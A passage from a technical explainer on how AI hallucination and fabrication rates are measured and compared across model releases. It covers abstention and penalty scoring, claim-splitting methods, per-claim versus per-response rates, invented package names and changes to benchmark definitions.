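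The same exercise gives a more favorable result for o3. To match o1 on PersonQA, o3 would have to drop 29 of its 92 answers, 17 of them wrong and 12 correct. So 59 percent of the dropped answers would be wrong, compared with 36 percent of all its answers. A fairly ordinary confidence score might identify such a set. o3 may therefore be no less reliable than o1 at equal coverage, and may differ only in answering more of the questions on which its confidence is low.

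Without confidence scores, a tester can compare models that decline about equally often. Bang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had similar false refusal rates, but that Claude hallucinated more when it answered. Such a comparison is only a partial correction, because the two models may have declined different questions.

Lower coverage doesn't guarantee a lower error rate among the remaining answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions after removing what each question referred to. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time, and coverage fell from 98 to 66 percent. Wrong answers fell from 38.5 to 34.5 percent of all prompts, but the error rate among attempted questions rose from about 39 to 52 percent.

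### Scoring with a penalty

Under a penalty rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, answering pays if the model is more than 50 percent sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 percent, and with 9 it is 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their preprint gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

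Plain accuracy does not penalize wrong answers and gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this grading. The model o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

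Some exams with *n* options per question deduct 1/(*n* − 1) points for a wrong answer, so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this rule to 31 models and found that the rankings stayed close to the rankings by accuracy. This isn't very surprising, because with four options the penalty is only a third of a point, and the models rarely abstained on the two easiest of the three tests.

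Wei and colleagues also try to combine accuracy with caution in the F-score they use for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which simplifies to 2*C*/(*N* + *T*), where *C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *T* the number of attempts. One more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38 percent, so any guess with a better than 19 percent chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards some guessing, and note that a fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this problem, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

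### The break-even penalty between two releases

A reader who can't settle on a penalty can ask at what penalty the preferred model changes. With accuracy *c* and error rate *w*, both as shares of all questions, a model scores *c* − *Lw*. Two releases, one of them marked with a prime, have equal scores when

*L* = (*c*′ − *c*) / (*w*′ − *w*)

The break-even penalty is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in error rate. The model with more correct and more wrong answers scores higher when the penalty is below this value and lower when it is above. If one model has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, as Heron 2 does compared with Heron 1, it scores higher at every penalty, so there is no break-even penalty.

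| More answers | More caution | Extra correct | Extra wrong | Break-even penalty | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 | 0.04 | 4% |
| o3 | o1 | 12 | 17 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9 | 17 | about 0.5 | about 35% |
| Otter 1 | Otter 2 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 80% |

Extra answers are counted per 100 questions. The first row uses SimpleQA, the second PersonQA and the third the revised AA-Omniscience questions. The last column converts the penalty *L* to a threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*). This equals the number of extra correct answers divided by all the extra answers, so it is roughly the chance that an additional answer from the less cautious model is right.

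o4-mini gives 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and on balance only 2 of them are correct. Someone would have to regard a wrong answer as almost harmless, costing less than a twenty-fifth of what a correct one is worth, to prefer o4-mini. Rounding in the published percentages could put the break-even anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

The choice between o1 and o3 is much closer. o3 is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than 0.71 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Above that ratio, o1 is better. A person brainstorming names to check later might well choose o3, while a person writing a biography without checking would be better off with o1. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Carbon reverses between accuracy and the net score because accuracy gives wrong answers a penalty of 0, the net score gives them a penalty of 1, and the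 two models break even at a penalty between those values.

A high break-even penalty should also be checked against declining every question, which scores zero at any penalty. A model scores above zero only if the penalty *L* is less than *c*/*w*, which is 2 for Otter 1 and 1 for Otter 2. Otter 2 overtakes Otter 1 only at penalties above 4, where both score below zero. So if declining carries no penalty, Otter 2 is not the best choice at any value of *L*.

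### Telling the model the penalty

These calculations apply a penalty that the models weren't told about. A model told the penalty might decline a different share of questions, which would change the break-even point. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, as some exams do in their instructions. If it isn't stated, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so no model can score best at every penalty unless it is always right. Stating it allows a single model to score best at every penalty by answering fewer questions as the penalty rises. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its correct and wrong answers at several stated penalties.

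In 2026 Kalai and colleagues used a version that Moon calls an open rubric. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, so the incentives are the same as under the penalty rule. According to Moon, the four frontier models in their case study abstained more as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained. So fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were correct in the first case, and fewer than 90 percent in the second.

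*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less response to the stated rule. It varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and declined on a model's behalf any question where its stated confidence fell below the threshold. On a very hard exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence was therefore useful, although the model didn't act on it. Declining every question would still have scored slightly better than −0.09.

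A high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model is following the rule, either. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that they declined 20 percent of questions under a stated threshold of 75 percent. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the rate ranged from 10 to 35 percent depending on how the rule was worded. Larger models may behave better, as the four in the earlier case study did. But if two releases received differently worded prompts, the wording alone could explain a large difference in their abstention rates, and therefore in their fabrication rates.

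### Declining too much

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of people and things, each including three specified facts. GPT-oss-20B declined 56 percent of the requests, GPT-5-mini 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 49 percent. The paper argues that abstaining this often severely limits a model's usefulness, and that a model should at least tell people where to find the information.

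One of their hallucination rates is the share of non-abstaining responses that don't match a description of the subject. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate of all 25 models, 7.7 percent, just below GPT-5's 8.2 percent. But GPT-5 declined only 10 percent of the requests and had an accuracy score of 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5-mini, so few people would choose the smaller model for its slightly lower hallucination rate.

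The accuracy score gives an abstention one of the three available points, so a model that declined everything would get about 33 percent before an adjustment for difficulty. Six of the 25 models scored less than that. Half of the Arctic questions had no correct option, so declining all of them would earn about 50 percent on a measure that rewards both correct answers and appropriate abstentions. ChatGPT Astra had the highest score, 54 percent. On average, removing the correct option made the eight models only 5 percentage points more likely to abstain, so much of their abstaining had little to do with whether a correct answer was available.

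The penalty rule can allow for this by charging for abstentions too. If each one costs *M* points, with *M* smaller than *L*, the score becomes *c* − *Lw* − *Ma*, where *a* is the share of questions declined. Since the three shares add up to 1, this ranks models in the same order as the original rule with a penalty of

(*L* − *M*) / (1 + *M*)

Deducting points for abstentions has the same effect on a ranking as lowering the penalty for wrong answers. On PersonQA, with one point deducted for each wrong answer and none for abstentions, o1 scores 31 points per 100 questions and o3 scores 26. If each abstention also loses half a point, perhaps because a member of staff then has to find the answer, o1 falls to 12.5 and o3 only to 22. o3 ranks above o1 once the deduction for an abstention exceeds about 0.17 points.

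## Counting false claims in long answers

The answer to a short factual question is usually either right or wrong. A biography may contain thirty statements, and a grader who gives the whole text one label treats one wrong date the same as an invented career. Most tests of long answers therefore count claims, which are the individual checkable statements in a text. The tester has to decide what counts as one claim, and whether to divide the number of false claims by the total number of claims or by the number of answers.

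### From an answer to a rate

To count false claims in a long answer, a language model first splits the answer into claims and drops those that nobody could check, such as opinions. It then checks the rest against a document, an encyclopedia or search results, and labels each one. Finally, the tester combines the labels into a rate.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented lighthouse: "The engineer Thomas Vance built Harrow Point lighthouse in 1871. It is the loveliest on the coast and still has its original lamp." One way to split it is:

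- Thomas Vance built Harrow Point lighthouse.
- Harrow Point lighthouse dates from 1871.
- Thomas Vance was an engineer.
- Harrow Point lighthouse is the loveliest on the coast.
- Harrow Point lighthouse still has its original lamp.

The last two claims name the lighthouse, although the original sentence has only "it", so that a grader who sees one claim alone knows what it is about. The remark about loveliness is an opinion, so it is not counted. If the lighthouse really dates from 1881 and the other three claims are true, one claim in four is false and the fabrication rate is 25 percent.

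OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a procedure for counting false claims in long answers. The model o3 lists every factual claim in a response, leaving out those that are irrelevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then check the claims on the web in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure.

Claims labelled "unsure" need their own counting rule. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are true, 4 are false and 6 are unsure. The fabrication rate is 4 percent if unsure claims stay in the total but don't count as fabrications, 4.3 percent if they are excluded, and 10 percent if they count as fabrications.

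### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular. It splits model-written biographies into "atomic facts" that each convey one piece of information, then checks these against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model attempted, leaving out refusals. Subtracting the score from 100 percent gives a strict fabrication rate, since a true fact that is missing from Wikipedia counts against the model.

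A model could do well on such a score by writing one safe sentence. FActScore's software therefore marks down biographies with fewer than ten facts. SAFE, a method from Google DeepMind's *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has a more general remedy. It checks claims with Google searches, so it isn't limited to subjects with a Wikipedia page, and it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the searches support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the number of facts a reader is assumed to want, with a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. If an answer has *T* claims, *S* of them supported, and *S* is no greater than *K*, this simplifies to

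F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

With *K* at 20, an answer with 10 claims, all true, has an F1@K score of 0.67, while an answer with 19 true claims and 3 false ones scores 0.90. The longer answer may well be more useful, but it is the only one that contains fabrications, so F1@K can't be used as a fabrication rate.

The formula has the same form as the F-score for SimpleQA, and it rewards guessing in the same way when an answer has fewer than *K* true claims. A model with a score of 0.67 can raise its expected score by adding any claim that is more than about 33 percent likely to be true. A higher *K* also favors models that write more. Readers comparing releases should look for the precision on its own.

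Longer answers also have an advantage on tests that award points for content on a checklist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) corrects for this in HealthBench, a test of health advice, by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Among the five releases it compares, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters per answer and had the highest score before the correction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

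VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) concentrates on the second step, which is to drop what can't be checked. Nearly every sentence of a biography is checkable, but advice and stories mix facts with opinions, suggestions and hypothetical cases. If these non-factual parts are counted as claims, a search finds no support for them, and the model appears to fabricate more than it does. When VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims, it uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each one refers to.

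### How finely to split

The lighthouse answer contains one mistake, the date, but its fabrication rate depends on the splitting rule:

| Splitting rule | Claims | False | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| One claim per fact, as listed above | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Also "Harrow Point has a lighthouse" and "The lighthouse has a lamp" | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| The four facts, plus "Vance built the lighthouse in 1871" | 5 | 2 | 40% |

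Splitting an answer into smaller claims tends to lower the fabrication rate because it adds trivially true claims to the denominator. It raises the rate if the splitter repeats the same mistake in several claims.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that the FActScore of the same text depends on the method used to split it into claims. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can inflate such scores with obvious or repetitive statements, and proposed filtering these out before scoring. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting sometimes helps fact-checking and sometimes hurts it, because smaller claims are easier to check but splitting introduces errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposed tests for the splitter, including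 whether it covers everything checkable in the text and whether each claim makes sense out of context. The paper's own splitter extracts a claim from an ambiguous sentence only if its confidence in the intended meaning is high.

Repetition within answers also affects the fabrication rate. In a 2026 study of code, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned nonexistent software packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names. Counting each name once would nearly halve the numerator and shrink the denominator by a different proportion.

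Using one splitter for both releases removes most of the problem. Some may remain if the releases differ in writing style, since a splitter could produce more claims from a terse list than from prose with the same content. The share of answers with at least one false claim depends much less on how answers are split. For example, the lighthouse answer counts as one answer with an error in all four rows of the table.

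### Per claim or per answer

If a model makes *n* claims in an answer, each has probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose an old release writes 20 claims per answer and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Then 33 percent of its answers contain at least one error. Its successor gets only 1.5 percent of claims wrong but writes 40 per answer, so 45 percent of its answers contain at least one error. The new release has a lower error rate per claim, but more of its answers contain errors. If it wrote 26 or fewer claims per answer, it would be better on both measures.

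The right unit depends on what people do with the answers. Someone who takes a single date from an answer cares about the rate per claim. Someone who forwards the whole answer to a client cares whether it contains any error. An editor who has to correct every mistake cares about the number of false claims per answer, which rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the example.

Errors are seldom independent, however. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, the employer and the prizes wrong together. Such clustering leaves the rate per claim, *p*, unchanged but concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If every answer has *n* claims, the share of answers with an error is lowest, at *p*, when the false claims fill some answers completely. It is highest when the false claims are spread over as many answers as possible, at *np* or 100 percent, whichever is lower. The range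 is 2 to 40 percent for the old release and 1.5 to 60 percent for the new one. The rate per answer therefore can't be calculated from the rate per claim and the length of the answers, so the tester has to count both the false claims and the answers that contain them.

### Pooling claims or averaging answers

A tester can calculate a rate per claim by pooling the claims from all answers and dividing the number of false ones by the total, or by calculating a rate for each answer and averaging the rates. FActScore uses the second method. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives "the percentage of claims across responses" with a factual error, which suggests pooling.

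Pooling gives long answers more weight. In this invented example, two releases each write about a famous person and an obscure one:

| | Famous person | Obscure person | Pooled | Average of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 2 of 40 false | 2 of 5 false | 8.9% | 22.5% |
| New release | 2 of 40 false | 6 of 20 false | 13.3% | 17.5% |

The error rate for the famous person is the same in both releases, and the rate for the obscure person falls from 40 to 30 percent, so the average of the two rates falls. But the pooled error rate rises, because the new release writes four times as much about the obscure person, for whom its error rate is higher.

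The difference between the two measures depends on how length and error rate vary together:

pooled rate = average rate + Cov(*n*, *p*) / mean of *n*

Here Cov(*n*, *p*) is the covariance between the number of claims in an answer and its error rate. If a model writes shorter answers on subjects where it makes more errors, the covariance is negative and the pooled rate is lower than the average of the per-answer rates. A release that no longer shortens these answers will look worse on the pooled rate than on the average. Whether it is worse depends on the reader, who now gets 14 true statements about the obscure person instead of 3, and 6 false ones instead of 2.

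### OpenAI's paired figures

OpenAI has published rates per claim and per response for several releases. For GPT-5 it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and a grading model that also had web access. It compared gpt-5-main, the fast version, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version, with o3. The first three columns of figures come from a chart that OpenAI published with the results, and the last two follow from them if every claim is either correct or false:

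| | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 |

The ranking of the two older models depends on the unit. o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per response.

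From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were false fell by 65 percent and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78 percent. For gpt-5-main, the falls were 26 and 44 percent. From the change of unit alone, one would expect the rate per response to fall by less than the rate per claim, as it usually does, because a response that goes from three false claims to one still contains an error.

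The rate per response fell more partly because gpt-5-thinking made about 15 percent fewer claims per response than o3, so its false claims per response fell by about 70 percent. The rest of the difference is probably because OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the rate per claim, but only major ones in the rate per response. If major errors were independent and all responses had the average length, they would have made up about 2.8 percent of o3's claims and 0.65 percent of gpt-5-thinking's, a fall of 77 percent. Major errors may therefore have fallen by more than minor ones, or they may have become more concentrated in a few responses.

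The size of the improvement also depends on the prompts. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on questions from FActScore and from LongFact, the prompt set that accompanies SAFE. On the ChatGPT prompts, its error rate per claim was a little over a third of o3's.

For later releases, OpenAI used a harder set of prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the model's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain an error. The gap between the two measures was wider when OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" and that its responses contained an error 3 percent less often.

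OpenAI probably meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.4's, as in its announcement of GPT-5.4, and the calculations below assume this. Taken literally, as a 23 percent increase in the share of correct claims, the figure would mean that at most 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were correct, since the share for GPT-5.5 can't exceed 100 percent.

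OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If errors are rare and independent, the share of responses with an error is roughly *np*, where *n* is the number of claims per response and *p* is the probability that a claim is false. GPT-5.5 would then have made about 0.97/0.77, or 1.26, times as many claims per response as GPT-5.4. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 1.22 times as many as GPT-5.2.

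Errors on flagged prompts are probably not rare, though, so a gap can appear even if responses stay the same length. If nearly every response contains several errors, removing some of them leaves most responses with at least one. Assuming that errors are independent and response length is constant, the GPT-5.4 figures would fit if about 80 percent of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, but the GPT-5.5 figures would require about 98 percent of GPT-5.4's to contain one. A rate of 98 percent is hard to believe even for these prompts, so the additional claims very probably explain much of the gap for GPT-5.5.

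Whether GPT-5.5 was a clear improvement on its predecessor depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole responses. Its individual claims were noticeably more accurate, but the share of responses without errors barely rose. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that the prompts also favor the newer model somewhat, because they are known failures of older models. On more representative prompts, OpenAI's monitoring suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, though the company suspects that removing personal details from the conversations produced false alarms.

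GPT-5.2 came between these comparisons. OpenAI describes it as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. The news site Aigazine gives these figures:

| | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If these figures are right, the false share of claims fell by about 47 percent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 34 percent. The figures for GPT-5 Thinking are harder to explain. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5 percent of the model's claims were false and 4.8 percent of its responses had a major error. By December, the rate for claims had fallen by three quarters, while the rate for responses had risen by half. OpenAI notes that it compares new releases with the latest versions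 of older models, but an update to the model seems unlikely to have caused this. If there were still about 7.5 claims per response, as in August, nearly every false claim would have to be a major error in a separate response. More likely, OpenAI was counting many more claims per response by December, either because the responses were longer or because the grader split them into smaller claims.

### Invented package names

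Code offers a cleaner test because a program can check some of the claims in it against a complete list. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, and if a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, it has made the package up. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* measured how often five models did this in April 2026. Each model received 39,969 programming requests in Python or JavaScript, about half from the question site Stack Overflow and half written by a language model. Five responses were missing, which left 199,840 responses in total.

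A program extracted package names from the installation commands and import statements in each response. It looked the names up in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as invented only if no check found it. Packages that appeared in the registry after the model named them still counted as invented. The rates below come from a recount that lowered the study's earlier figures by about a fifth.

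The study divides in two ways. The rate per mention is the share of all package mentions that are invented, and the rate per request is the share of all requests that led to at least one invented name. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| | Per mention | Per request | Refused | Per answered request | Mentions per answered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.37% | 0.77 |
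| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.39% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.69% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.71% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.14% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per request, partly because it declined 31.5 percent of the requests or returned no usable code. Dividing by answered requests instead of all requests puts the model third.

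Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's extreme rankings is statistically secure. Its rate per mention isn't significantly different from Gemini's or DeepSeek's, and its rate per request isn't significantly different from Haiku's. But its ranking against Sonnet does reverse, because it is worse per mention (5.02 against 4.09 percent) and better per request (2.15 against 2.75 percent). Both differences are significant.

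Refusals explain only part of that reversal. GPT-5.4-mini still has the lower rate per answered request because it mentions about 0.71 packages per answer, compared with 1.06 for Sonnet. A programmer who installs one suggested package faces more risk with GPT-5.4-mini, while one who runs a whole answer faces slightly more with Sonnet. This assumes that the requests GPT-5.4-mini refused were no harder than the rest, but they may have been harder. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not represent what it can do.

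The unit also affects how large a difference looks. All five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript. Per mention, the Python rate was about two to three times the JavaScript rate, and per request it was five to nine times as high.

### Author lists and three definitions of error

Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. The papers came from eight fields and ranged from almost uncited to very highly cited. Each name in a model's list is in effect one claim. A program sorted the names into matches (*M*), invented authors (*H*) and real authors whom the model left out (*U*), and the researchers calculated three error rates:

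| Rate | Formula | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors relative to the longer list | 1 − *M* / max(*M* + *H*, *M* + *U*) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Errors among all distinct names | (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Harmonic mean of the invented and omitted shares | 2*HU* / ((*M* + *H*)*U* + (*M* + *U*)*H*) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The three definitions can give very different rates for a single answer. If a model names all three real authors and adds five invented ones, the first two rates are 0.625, but the third is zero because the model omitted nobody. Over the whole sample, the definitions produce almost the same rankings. GPT-4o is the worst model under all three, and the order of the eight fields in its results is the same each time. The only change is that Claude and DeepSeek swap places under the third definition, by a margin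 so small that rounding could account for nearly all of it.

This agreement is partly due to the difficulty of the task. When a model gets no author right, all three rates equal 1, and for papers with two citations or fewer the average error rate was above 0.98. The invented share of the models' lists was also close to the omitted share of the real lists, with an average difference of 0.007 across the citation levels. The prompt required a list of names, so no model could lower its rate by declining to answer.

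The agreement doesn't hold for every way of counting. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them invented. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave 10 names, 7 of them invented. Answers about the papers with many authors therefore contained about three times as many fabrications, even though a smaller share of the names was invented (70 percent, compared with 92 percent for single-author papers).

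## Writing down what counts as a fabrication, and recording when it changes

Two fabrication rates with the same denominator and unit may still not be comparable, because the tester may have changed the questions, the prompt or the grader between measurements. All three affect which responses are counted, so a full case definition has to specify them as well as the meaning of "fabrication".

### The parts of a case definition

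| Part | Example of a change | Likely effect on the fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Dropping questions that most models answer correctly | Rises over all questions and over attempts |
| Source of truth and its date | Updating an old answer key | Rises for older models, falls for newer ones |
| Severity threshold | Counting every error instead of only major ones | Rises |
| Partly correct answers | Counting them as wrong | Rises |
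| Unsupported statements | Counting them as fabrications | Rises |
| Prompt | Telling the model that it may decline | Usually falls over all questions, can go either way over attempts |
| Tools | Switching on web search | Usually falls |
| Grader and its version | Moving to a stricter grader | Rises |

The definition should include how the tester chose the question set. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, were chosen partly by trying them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a few other models. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models directly with others on this test because the questions may be biased against them. Comparing o1 with a later OpenAI model on it would probably overstate the progress.

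The source of truth needs a date because facts change. In March 2025, the number of recognized moons of Saturn rose from 146 to 274. An answer key from 2024 marks "274" as wrong, which penalizes a new release for having newer training data. Updating the key instead penalizes older models that still answer "146".

The severity threshold can matter more than anything else on the list. If 20 of 100 responses contain an error and 6 of those contain a serious one, the rate is 20 percent if every error counts and 6 percent if only serious ones do. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which a "material" hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. Unless the tester defines "material", each grader has to decide which hallucinations qualify.

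A medical test from the same company shows why the definition has to cover unsupported statements. Graders check each response against a patient's records and fail it if it contains a claim that contradicts them. Under a literal reading of this rule, a response can pass even if it invents a detail that the records don't mention.

Two organizations can run the same benchmark with different prompts, tools or graders. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but gives models extracted text and page images, whereas Surge AI gives them the original file. Artificial Analysis also uses a different grader, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

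Recording a grader's name may not be enough either. When Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* compared several ways of detecting hallucinations, it used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as graders and got very different results from an earlier paper that had used the same prompt. Precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinations that the grader flags) had nearly swapped values. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. The company sells a rival grader, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but recording a grader's exact dated version takes almost no effort.

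Readers also need to know the version and settings of the model under test, although these aren't part of the case definition. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 with low reasoning effort and 58 with maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The o1 figures in the o3 system card come from the latest version of o1, and OpenAI notes that they may differ slightly from the ones it published when o1 came out.

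### Dropping questions that models answer correctly

Testers often remove questions that have become too easy. In an invented example, a benchmark has 6,000 questions, and the tester removes 2,000 that both the old and the new release of a model answered correctly, without running either release again.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Over all questions | Over attempts | Share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
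| Old release, 6,000 questions | 3,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Old release, 4,000 questions | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| New release, 6,000 questions | 4,200 | 900 | 900 | 15% | 18% | 50% |
| New release, 4,000 questions | 2,200 | 900 | 900 | 22.5% | 29% | 50% |

Suppose the tester drops *D* questions that were answered correctly. The error rate over all questions goes from *W*/*N* to *W*/(*N* − *D*), and the error rate over attempts goes from *W*/*T* to *W*/(*T* − *D*). The old release's net score falls from 40 to 10.

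The new release gives a quarter fewer wrong answers than the old one on either set of questions. But if the tester published the old release's result before the change and the new release's result after it, the published error rate would rise from 20 to 22.5 percent of all questions, or from 25 to 29 percent of attempts. A reader might then conclude that the new release fabricates more.

The error share of non-correct responses stays at 50 percent throughout because its denominator never included correct answers. This is an advantage for anyone who follows a benchmark over several versions. The share stays exactly the same only if the model answered every dropped question correctly. If the old release had got 150 of the 2,000 wrong and declined 50, its share would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent.

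### AA-Omniscience v1.1

The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000, also on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published as a sample, along with saturated questions, which models now answer too well for the results to distinguish between them. It also added new questions and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis warns that scores are "not directly comparable with v1".

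Artificial Analysis found that net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, which is much less than one might expect from the invented example. Since the average fall is well above the median, some models must have lost much more than the typical one. Others gained, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose net score rose from 43 to 46.

The likely explanation is that the revisions had opposite effects on scores. Removing easy questions lowers scores, but correcting a faulty answer key raises them, because right answers that the old key marked wrong now count as correct. In the example above, if 100 of the old release's 1,200 wrong answers were really correct, fixing the key would lower its error rate from 20 to about 18 percent of all questions and from 50 to about 48 percent of non-correct responses. The new questions could have raised or lowered scores.

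The leaderboard charts each model's net score under both versions. Artificial Analysis notes beside the chart that the lower scores reflect "the dataset change, not model regression". That must be right for the models in the chart, because each is compared with itself. The note doesn't help a reader who has an old model's score from version 1 and a new model's score from version 1.1.

Artificial Analysis had already changed the grader twice while the test was at version 1. Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google deprecated the older model, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview in August 2026. The company records both changes in the version history of its Intelligence Index, so the test's own version number stayed the same. Two hallucination rates labelled "AA-Omniscience" from before October 2026 may therefore come from different graders.

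When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the August change, it wrote that most models had moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. This is weak evidence that their hallucination rates hardly changed, because the hallucination rate counted for only 4 percent of the Index at the time. It would have had to change by 25 percentage points to move the Index by one point on its own.

The company updated all its published results to the new version, so the leaderboard is consistent on any given day. The change affects people who compare the current leaderboard with an earlier paper, news article or saved copy.

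### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

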